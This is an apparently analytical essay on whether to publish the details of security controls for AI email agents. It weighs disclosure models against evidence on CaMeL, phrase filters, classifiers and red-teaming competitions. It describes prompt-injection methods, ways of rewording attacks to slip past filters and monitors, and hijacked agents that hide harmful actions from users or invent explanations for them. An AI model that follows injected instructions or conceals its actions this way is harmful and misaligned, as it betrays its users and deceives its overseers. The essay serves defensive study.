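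These texts show that lawmakers accept security as a reason for redaction. They are a weaker precedent for restricting a generic checklist, because they concern reports in which a developer describes its own models and defences. Such a report is closer to a completed assessment, and the harm from publishing a particular company's unfixed weaknesses is easier to see. The California law is also aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. It was not written for smaller incidents, such as an attack on a dental practice's inbox.

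### Leaks, outsiders and weak controls

Granick's objection that restricted material leaks applies to any scheme with many vetted readers. Publishers can reduce the number of readers, as Anthropic has done internally. It previously promised its fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July 2026 it has committed to sharing them with at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. A standards group that wants thousands of operators to use its list has much less room to limit readers, because every operator who needs the exact rule could pass it on.

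A better reply is to restrict only what the publisher can replace or what will soon stop mattering. Test material can qualify. Maple and colleagues mention one benchmark whose makers generate new prompts and another whose makers control access and issue new versions. If a set of test emails leaks, the publisher can write another. Thresholds can also qualify if the checklist tells every operator to set an hourly limit on messages but lets each choose the number. A leak then exposes only one operator, though auditors will find it harder to compare operators. A gap in a widely used product cannot be changed at will, and keeping it secret for years would force operators to rely on everyone who knows about it to stay silent.

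The restriction on gaps should therefore have an end date. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers who find a way round a model's safeguards give the provider enough time to respond before the method becomes common knowledge. A checklist publisher could tell suppliers about the calendar invitations at once, then publish the gap on a set date whether or not every supplier had closed it. Late adopters would still face some danger after publication, but the supplier would have had a chance to protect them.

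An end date also helps with the complaint that vetting shuts out honest testers. Happe and Cito favour having model providers control access to cyber capabilities, but they admit that restricting access to permitted users raises questions of fairness and policing. An independent researcher in a country without a well-known security institute may be as capable as an approved laboratory and still be refused access. With an end date, she would have to wait but would not be permanently excluded. Publishers can also release some tests and withhold others. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, dividing more than 24,000 test prompts in each supported language between a public practice set and a private official set. If a security checklist were divided this way, the dental practice could run the public tests itself and ask its supplier for the official result.

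The official result is only as reliable as the organisation that produces it, and a publisher with weak controls has a motive to call them sensitive to avoid disclosing them. Maple and colleagues answer that reviewers should check the retained evidence, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's word alone. MLCommons keeps its prompts, outputs and scoring records for this purpose. In the review it has reported so far, one of its own member organisations examined the attack code.

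Outsiders have some experience of judging redactions. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report, asked for further evidence that was not public, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions in the process. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, METR had access to a version with five passages that the public cannot see. This gives readers good reason to believe that those passages do not conceal something that would overturn the public argument, but only if they trust METR.

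The value of this arrangement depends on how often outside review happens. Anthropic's policy requires one only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not used this power, and lists outside review first among the things that would settle the questions the August 2026 report left open. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but observes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

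A checklist publisher could adopt a stricter rule with modest effort, because it has much less to show a reviewer than a developer does. It could give the restricted tests and the list of open gaps to a reviewer with no stake in the products, let that reviewer choose what to examine, and commit in advance to publishing the reviewer's opinion of what was withheld and why.

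## When publication lowers total harm

Supporters of full publication and their critics agree that a public checklist helps both defenders and attackers. They disagree about who gains more, and the answer may differ between entries. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, built a model for such cases about twenty years before the first checklists for AI agents appeared.

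### Two slogans and a grid

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that cannot both be true as general rules. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can examine a system will find its faults and help to repair them. Military and intelligence experts prefer the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire wrote in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), his message announcing the paper, that both slogans are often wrong.

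Swire replaced the slogans with two questions. The first is how much disclosure would help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The second is how much it would help defenders by teaching them to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the paper, names the four cases that result. The table adds an example from the email agent to each case; the examples are not Swire's.

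| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source: advice to limit where the agent can send mail | Information sharing: the unfixed gap for calendar invitations |
| Little help to defenders | Public domain: a warning about prompt injection that everyone has already read | Military: the hourly number of messages that sets off one company's alarm |

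The open-source and military cases are easy to decide, and secrecy achieves nothing in the public domain. Information sharing is the difficult case because the same facts are valuable to both attackers and defenders. Swire gives the example of the FBI and the CIA exchanging information, in an abstract circulated in *more on Interesting article on security and disclosure* (Farber, 2004).

A checklist can contain entries from all four cells, so its publisher can decide separately whether to publish each entry. David Byrden made a related point in a message that Farber (2004) forwarded to the same readers in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. Byrden wrote that supporters of disclosure have never recommended disclosing everything, and that the two slogans therefore conflict less than Swire claimed.

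Swire thought the answer also depended on who the defenders were. An army can tell its own soldiers about a weakness without telling the enemy, and can order them to fix it. Disclosure does more good when a system has many outside users and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or make them act. This describes the customers for AI agents fairly well. For example, a standards group doesn't know which dental practices have bought an email agent, and it couldn't order them to limit whom the agent can email.

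### Why repeated attacks weaken secrecy

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft of the model, Swire explains why secrecy works better for armies than for most computer systems. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but an intruder who survives will step round it next time, and so will any friends who hear about it. How long the pit remains useful depends on how many times people attack, how much an attacker learns from each attempt and how easily attackers pass on what they learn.

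In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) confirmed that the finished paper uses these three variables to explain why computer security often differs from physical security. In the draft, he reduced them to the single question of how closely each attack resembles a first attack.

The householder can also fill in old pits and dig new ones between visits, so that last week's map is useless. Swire treated changing the defence, for example by changing a password, as a way to turn a repeated attack back into a first one. He thought this worth doing whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but he didn't count the speed of such changes as a fourth variable. He suggested that software companies might even ship a program in as many as five million slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on another, though he warned that the variations could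 introduce new bugs.

Hidden defenses work poorly in most computer systems because attackers can probe them repeatedly. Swire reported that the US military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month, and attackers lost almost nothing when a probe failed. An email agent has the same problem, since it accepts messages from anyone. An attacker can try a hundred versions of the same request and share any that work. The attacker learns much more from an agent that replies to strangers than from one that silently files their mail.

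Detection is an exception. An intruder who falls into a pit knows where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. Swire therefore thought that, considering security alone, surveillance methods should usually stay secret in computer security too. This supports keeping the threshold for an operator's alarm secret, provided the alarm is silent. If the alarm stops the agent from sending mail, an attacker who can see that the mail has stopped will soon work out the threshold.

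Attackers also share information less efficiently than the internet allows. Network security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow a script they don't understand, so they get stuck if a step fails. Secrecy may continue to stop these attackers after more skilled ones have learned the secret, but an AI model that could repair the script for them would shorten the time it does so.

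### Dave Aitel's objection

Swire announced his paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, where people discuss software flaws, and Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied the next morning. Aitel (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, called Swire's paper "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. He thought analogies with the physical world did not work at all for information. He pointed out that people know whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone broke into their computer.

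Aitel's most specific complaint concerned an imaginary program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. Swire had written that a hacker with only one copy would find experimenting too risky. Aitel answered that a hacker can run the same copy as many times as necessary. In his second message, *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) distinguished two meanings of "attack". Researchers attack a program by studying it on their own machines, where they can always restore it to its original state. The other meaning is breaking into somebody else's computer over a network.

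Swire admitted that he could have written the example better. He added that an attacker may not have continuous access to software on another person's system. He also said that Aitel had accepted the paper's central point about the number of attacks by insisting on unlimited attempts. Aitel denied this and accused Swire of misrepresenting what he had said.

As Swire said, the example supports his model, because unlimited private study is an extreme form of repeated attack and the model already implies that hidden traps will fail against it. But Aitel's distinction improves the model, because an attacker who rehearses on a private copy leaves no trace, while one who has to probe the target may set off an alarm or find that the defender has changed the control.

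Aitel mentioned web applications as one of the few kinds of software that researchers have to study on someone else's machines. Many AI agents are similar, because the supplier runs the software. An attacker can often buy an account and study its default controls, but cannot use it to read the settings another customer has chosen. Publishing a default rule therefore reveals less to attackers than publishing one they could learn only by probing their target.

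Aitel's remark about the chair is also a good argument against relying on secrets. An operator whose agent depends on a hidden rule may not notice when attackers discover it, and so may not know when to change it.

He also complained that Swire never defined "effective" and that nobody could test the paper's claims. This criticism is fair. In *Swire on Disclosure*, even Shostack, an admirer, called the model semi-mathematical because it ranks its variables as high or low without giving them numbers. Shostack expected people to have trouble estimating L, Swire's symbol for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and to make bad decisions when they guessed too low. In his reply, Swire agreed that L was often hard to estimate.

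### A test with five quantities

A simple calculation can show which numbers matter most. The test below is this reference's own illustration, and neither Swire nor his critics proposed it. It concerns one control on a checklist, such as the limit on an email agent's recipients, and uses five quantities:

- *s* is the share of deployments that already have the control
- *a* is the share that adopt it because of the publication
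- *p* is the success rate of attacks on unprotected deployments
- *q* is the success rate on protected deployments when the attacker does not know about the control
- *k* is the success rate on protected deployments when the attacker does know

Before publication, attacks on the protected share succeed at rate *q* and all the others succeed at rate *p*. The average success rate is:

*sq* + (1 − *s*)*p*

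After publication more deployments have the control, but attackers know about it. The average becomes:

(*s* + *a*)*k* + (1 − *s* − *a*)*p*

Subtracting the average after publication from the average before it leaves *a*(*p* − *k*) − *s*(*k* − *q*). If the number of attacks stays the same, publication reduces the number that succeed when:

*a*(*p* − *k*) > *s*(*k* − *q*)

Publication lowers total harm when new adopters gain more from installing the control than earlier adopters lose when attackers find out about it.

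Suppose that 20% of deployments already have the control (*s* = 0.2) and publication persuades another 30% to add it (*a* = 0.3). An uninformed attacker succeeds 60% of the time against unprotected deployments (*p* = 0.6) and 10% of the time against protected ones (*q* = 0.1). The average success rate before publication is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50.

If the control works well against informed attackers, with *k* = 0.2, the average falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If informed attackers can usually get past it, with *k* = 0.55, the average rises to 0.575. Publication breaks even at *k* = 0.40. In general, the break-even value of *k* is (*ap* + *sq*)/(*a* + *s*), so a control that few people have adopted can lose more of its effectiveness before publication does net harm.

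Wider adoption cannot always make up for a weak control. With *k* = 0.55, attacks would succeed 55% of the time even if every operator adopted the control, compared with 50% before publication. With *k* = 0.2, publication reduces successful attacks once more than 5% of deployments have the control. For a recipient limit that the mail server enforces, *k* should be close to *q*, so the right side of the inequality is almost zero and very little adoption is needed. For a filter, *k* may be far above *q*.

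Publication may also change quantities that the inequality holds constant. In the favourable example, the gain disappears if attacks increase by 25%, since 1.25 × 0.40 = 0.50. It also disappears if the published material raises the success rate against unprotected deployments from 0.6 to 0.8, as could happen if the checklist includes verification tests.

The calculation assumes that attackers choose targets at random. If they could recognise and avoid every protected deployment, 60% of attacks would succeed, which is worse than before publication. Leaked assessments could help them do so. The calculation also assumes that every successful attack does equal harm, that all attackers read the list, and that new adopters install the control as competently as the early ones did. It leaves out changes in how people use their agents. An operator who feels safer after adding a control may give the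 agent access to more mailboxes, which would make each successful attack more damaging.

### How early adopters can lose

The average does not show the large differences between groups of operators. The next table applies the same numbers to 1,000 deployments, assuming one attack on each.

| Deployments | Successful attacks before publication | After, if *k* = 0.2 | After, if *k* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
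| 200 that already had the control | 20 | 40 | 110 |
| 300 that adopt it because of the list | 180 | 60 | 165 |
| 500 that never adopt it | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 575 |

In the favourable case, publication lowers the total by 100 but doubles successful attacks on early adopters, who had already protected themselves without being told to. The 300 new adopters receive all the benefit.

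Early adopters therefore have a reason to oppose publication even when it would reduce total harm. They may also have more influence over the decision than the dental practice, because organisations that can devise their own controls are the most likely to have experts to send to a standards group. Swire took up this conflict in a later paper. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he argued that people who write software or run systems may disclose much more or less than would be best for everyone, partly because they also consider their competitive position. A bank that has already limited its agent's recipients gains no security by telling other banks how, and it may lose an advantage over them.

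Early adopters may also have more to lose from each attack. If a successful attack on one of them does more than six times the harm of an attack on anyone else, publication increases total harm even with *k* = 0.2. A checklist that mostly repeats what hospitals and banks already do could meet this condition, but one that repeats what small software companies do probably would not.

A publisher can reduce the loss by telling operators in advance when the list will come out and what it will contain. Operators who rely on a replaceable setting, such as the number of messages that triggers an alarm, can then change it. Attackers who read the old number on the list would face something close to Swire's first attack. Operators who rely on a shared filter have fewer options, but they could add a second control before publication.

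### How long the cost lasts

The inequality leaves out the possibility that attackers discover the control without the list. In practice some would, and early adopters would then face a success rate of *k* even if no one had published the list. Publication therefore harms early adopters only until attackers would have learned about the control anyway, but it helps new adopters for as long as they would otherwise have gone without it.

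This can reverse the result for a weak control, but only slowly. With *k* = 0.55, publication raises the average success rate from 0.50 to 0.575 for as long as the control would have stayed secret. Once attackers had discovered the control, the average without publication would have been 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.59, so publication then lowers the rate by 0.015. Each month of lost secrecy therefore takes five months to offset. Publication takes one year to make up for its initial harm if attackers would have needed two months to discover the control, and twelve years if they would have needed two years, by which time few operators will still be using the same agent.

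Slow adoption adds to the harm. Even with *k* = 0.2, the average success rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.52 until the first new adopters added the control. Those early weeks could matter, since *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of ordinary software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets.

Experts disagree about how quickly attackers would learn without help. Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, rejects the idea that hackers cannot find flaws on their own. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that secrecy works in many cases, but generally not for long against determined attackers. Cybersecurity Wiki's *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure* summarises research in which attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until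 publication, which is some evidence that attackers discover flaws gradually.

Swire compared attackers' knowledge to a theory about stock markets, in which share prices already reflect everything that anyone knows. If attackers were equally efficient, they would learn nothing from publication. He doubted that they always were, because people who wrote software told him that finding new flaws took a lot of work and expertise. Aitel replied that most people who look for flaws earn between what a petrol station attendant and a first-year lawyer earn, so the work is about as hard as those jobs. Shostack observed that attackers need only enough information to continue by themselves, and that outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground market supplies it. Swire accepted that, if this was right, there was less reason for secrecy.

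### Quantities nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured *s* or *a* for AI agents in ordinary use. Researchers have measured attack success in laboratory tests of particular agents and controls, but those results do not provide *p*, *q* and *k* across all deployments. Nobody knows how many extra attacks a checklist causes or how soon attackers would otherwise have discovered its contents.

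Suppliers that run agents for thousands of customers could fill some of these gaps. They can count how many customers have switched on a recipient limit, and could count again a month after a checklist recommends it. Comparing that change with the change for a similar setting that the checklist omits would give a rough estimate of *a*. Success rates would be harder to measure because of the problem Aitel raised with his stolen chair. A supplier can count the attacks it blocks and those customers report, but it will miss some that succeed.

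## Whether agent controls still work once attackers know them

Publishing a control does little harm if the control stops informed attackers almost as often as uninformed ones. That depends mainly on what the control checks. A list of approved recipients checks where a message is going, so rewording the message won't get it past the list. A filter for suspicious phrases checks wording, which the attacker chooses, so an attacker who knows the phrases can avoid them.

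Operators already use both kinds of control. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, and zero-trust design, in which no request is trusted just because of where it came from. It also mentions newer methods, such as getting a model to rank instructions by their source.

### Limits on tools and network access

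An attacker who knows that an email agent cannot open web pages or run programs will skip attacks that need either. The limit still works, because no text in an email can give the agent a tool its operator left out. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who recommend building agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks. An agent that can only sort mail into folders is less useful than one with full control of the mailbox, but someone who hijacks it can only misfile messages.

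An attacker who knows an agent's limits also knows which tools it can still use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. A list of approved recipients has the same weakness if it is too broad. For example, an operator who approves a whole public email service instead of individual addresses also approves every attacker with an account there. A checklist can prevent this mistake by specifying what an entry on the list should look like. It doesn't need to include any operator's actual list, from which an attacker could learn whose account to break into first.

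### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Many agents need to email a wide range of people, so their operators need a finer control than a fixed limit. Google DeepMind proposed one called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the agent may use it in a particular action.

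Simon Willison, the software developer who gave prompt injection its name, had earlier suggested part of the design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

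1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, with instructions to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
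4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the user's policies already list Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the instruction, so the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but without tools it can only return a wrong address. Willison's earlier two-model design had no tags and would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL's interpreter checks the address against the policy before anything leaves the mailbox.

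An attacker can know all of this and still be unable to add a step to the program or remove a tag. The policies themselves can also be public. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe an extension of CaMeL that states policies in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold as a program runs. One of their rules covers payments:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

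**AG** means "at every point on every path the program could take", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Data is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. A value calculated from several others is only as trusted as the least trusted of them, so copying an address through five steps does not make it trusted, and the wording of an email cannot change the result.

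CaMeL applies its policies at each tool call, whereas CaMeLoT examines the whole program before it starts. Checking the whole program first lets an operator enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

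### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Much of the evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, team messaging and banking. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

A later test by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that the protection prevents more tasks from being completed. CaMeL, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. On 22 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed a plan that failed to do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model would probably do better. On another 17, both systems blocked the plan, so the security rules stopped more than one legitimate task in six. In everyday use, the systems would probably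 ask the user about some of those 17 tasks instead of refusing them. The test did not include an unprotected agent, so the total effect of the protection on task completion is unknown.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking also lose much of their performance under this kind of protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Because the planning model cannot see the screen, it must plan for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

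Foerster and colleagues assumed an informed attacker who knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the agent's plan. This attacker cannot make the agent take a step that is missing from the plan, but may mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the agent follows a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. It is hard to write a policy that prevents this because the same click can log in to a website or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any defence against this deception to be probabilistic, and an attacker who can predict the plan has an advantage over one who cannot.

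CaMeL also depends on people writing good policies and keeping them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of Python make it hard to prove where data can flow. Publishing a policy exposes any mistakes to both attackers and reviewers, but the operator can correct them much faster than a developer can retrain a model.

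Even a correct policy doesn't ensure that the data is true. If a stranger's email gives the wrong time for a meeting, CaMeL may include that time in a summary.

### Human approval

An attacker who knows that a person must approve each payment has a reason to make the payment look routine. How much this helps the attacker depends on how often the agent asks for approval and what it shows the person. Willison warns of user fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests begin to approve everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message when he was tired from jet lag. This single case doesn't show how often experts are fooled, but it makes it hard to argue that training alone will solve the problem.

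The person may also see a false account of what the agent is doing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a hijacked agent may leave a harmful action out of its final reply or invent a plausible explanation for it. Users can often open a log of the agent's tool calls, but these logs are too long and complex to inspect effectively. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the tool request, not from the agent's description. A checklist can safely include the details of this control, because an attacker who knows what the screen shows still cannot change it.

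Exemptions need more care. If payments under $100 don't need approval, an attacker who knows the figure can ask for a series of payments below it. If the payment system also enforces a daily limit on the total, both figures can be public, like the bank's $5,000 limit.

### Filters that look for known wording

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested which defences stop which of the risks on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, using four small simulated chat services. The first had no defences. The second had a filter that refused messages matching any of eight patterns, and the third had usage limits, including a maximum of five requests a second. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, required a login to access its list of tools, and used software to remove passwords and personal data. Maiorano sent the same 17 test attacks to each service ten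 times and counted the responses that revealed a weakness. For each service, the counts were the same in all ten runs.

| Risk | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
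| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Based on these results, a supplier with only the phrase filter could report a perfect score for jailbreaks. But when Maiorano tried a larger set of 60 attacks, the filter blocked only 4 of the 20 jailbreaks (20%). A language model then reworded each attack in five ways, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 reworded jailbreaks (5%). The filter also blocked 2 of the 8 original attempts to extract the system prompt (25%), but none of the 40 reworded ones.

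These samples are small, a single model did all the rewording, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 new versions by hand to see whether they kept their original purpose. However, the fall from a perfect score to 20% came from using a broader set of attacks, with no rewording. This suggests that the perfect score mostly reflected how well the filter's patterns matched the first 17 attacks.

The phrase filter is deterministic, and its failure shows that a control can be consistent and still stop working once it is published. To keep working, a control must also check something that the attacker cannot easily change without giving up the attack.

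Maiorano concludes that usage limits resist rewording. This makes sense because a limit on the number of requests doesn't depend on their wording, but the experiment hardly tests it. The limits blocked none of the 60 attacks before or after rewording, so rewording could not have lowered the block rate. An error that Maiorano found and corrected is more informative. In an early run, the test software sent its messages quickly, and the services with usage limits appeared to block at least 98% of them. When the software sent the messages more slowly, the service that had only usage limits blocked none. The limit worked as designed both times, but an operator who relied on it to stop prompt injection would lose that protection as soon as attackers learned what the limit was.

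Maiorano also placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and got the same rates as with the phrase filter alone. The scoring counted only one fixed refusal phrase and two error codes, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

The published material includes both sets of attacks, the reworded versions and the simulated services. Some well-known test sets have more than 500 attacks, but Maiorano kept the main set small because the aim was to demonstrate a method, not to cover many attacks. Maiorano defends the release by arguing that the attacks were already public and would need adapting before they worked on a real service. The scanning software stayed private, partly for intellectual property reasons. Maiorano thinks defenders gain more from this release than a sophisticated attacker would. That comparison leaves out unskilled attackers,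 who benefit most from ready-made material.

### A filter that held up better

Anthropic's newer filters against jailbreaks have done much better than a list of phrases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that stops Claude Sonnet 4.5 from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity as it writes a reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores (*z*):

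*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The system evaluates each reply together with its question, because attackers had got past earlier filters with replies that looked harmless on their own. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it scored conversations without interrupting them and flagged 0.05% of queries.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to find a jailbreak that would answer eight questions about such weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. That is 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation of filters. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

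That last result needs some caution because testers in Anthropic's reward programme had also failed to find such a jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the programme then found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic was also reporting results for its own product.

The filter is still a useful counter-example, because Anthropic published its design in some detail, including the weights in the formula. Outsiders cannot build an exact copy from the design, because the probe depends on the internal activity of a model that Anthropic does not release. Attackers therefore have to test their ideas through Anthropic's service, where the company can observe them. This supports publishing how a filter works while keeping the trained filter private. The tests do not show how much publication helps attackers, because they compared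 versions of the filter and did not compare testers who knew the design with testers who didn't.

Operators of email agents should not expect the same success rate. Questions about weapons are a narrow subject, whereas ordinary emails contain many harmless instructions, such as "please forward this to Anna". An attacker also needs only one success to get a private document, not detailed answers to six questions. Many other filters have fared worse. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers adapted to published defences and easily got past some with a reported attack success rate of zero.

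### Model training

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside text. An attacker gains little from knowing about this training, because it produces no written rule to read. The attacker learns more by trying attacks and seeing which ones work.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo, a public test set, succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, so the attackers did not need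 detailed knowledge of each one. The model is now old, so the 81% is little guide to how current models would do, but a developer who had relied on the public test set would have badly underestimated the risk.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The lower result suggests that the agent resisted some tasks much more consistently than others, which is why CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

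The largest test of trained models is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in scenarios covering office tools, coding and computer use. To succeed, a participant usually had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

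Real attacks could succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, an advantage that most real attackers lack. But many attempts were failed experiments, which a real attacker could skip by starting with an attack that already works. A low rate can still matter if an attacker can easily make many attempts. With an independent 0.5% chance on each attempt, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but successes against each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate during the competition.

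The competition also showed how much attackers gain when someone else shares a working attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, which anyone can download, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

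The organisers took account of this when they decided what to publish. They released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, but withheld the rest of the attack text. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and the two government institutes received everything. This choice of what to publish protects closed models better than open ones, because attacks on Qwen as a whole worked fairly often on other weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that comparing how well models resist attacks can help users choose one. For this, users need the attack success rate for each model, but not the text of the attacks.

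### Behavioural monitoring

Monitoring software looks for signs that someone has hijacked an agent, such as a sudden increase in outgoing mail. An attacker who knows only that monitoring exists may give up or work more slowly, either of which helps the operator, but one who knows the exact signals can try to avoid them.

Some attacks would be hard to detect even without this knowledge. The harmful actions in the competition resembled the agent's legitimate work, so an alarm for unusual activity would have little to detect. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marked an important message as read so that the user would miss a deadline. Dziemian and colleagues say it is still unknown whether monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity would catch attacks that leave no trace in its replies.

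### Which entries to publish in detail

The evidence supports publishing exact rules for controls that limit what an agent can do, and being more selective about what to publish for controls designed to recognise attacks. The table applies this distinction to each type of control.

| Control | Publish in detail | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and network limits | The rule, and what a valid list entry looks like | Each operator's own list |
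| Separation of instructions from data | The design and general policies | Unfixed ways to mislead the model that reads outside data |
| Human approval | Which actions need approval and what the screen must show | Unfixed ways round an operator's approval step |
| Filters | How the filter works and its error rates | The trained filter, its thresholds and inputs that get past it |
| Model training | Success rates for each model and task | Working attacks, especially those that transfer |
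| Monitoring | The events to record and who should review them | The signals and numbers that set off an alarm |

Tests of these controls also differ in what they reveal to attackers. To test a list of approved recipients, an operator can have the agent write to an address outside the list and check that nothing arrives. An attacker who runs this test learns only that the list works. A test for a filter needs examples of attacks. The publisher can release sample attacks and keep the official set private, as MLCommons does with its safety benchmark.

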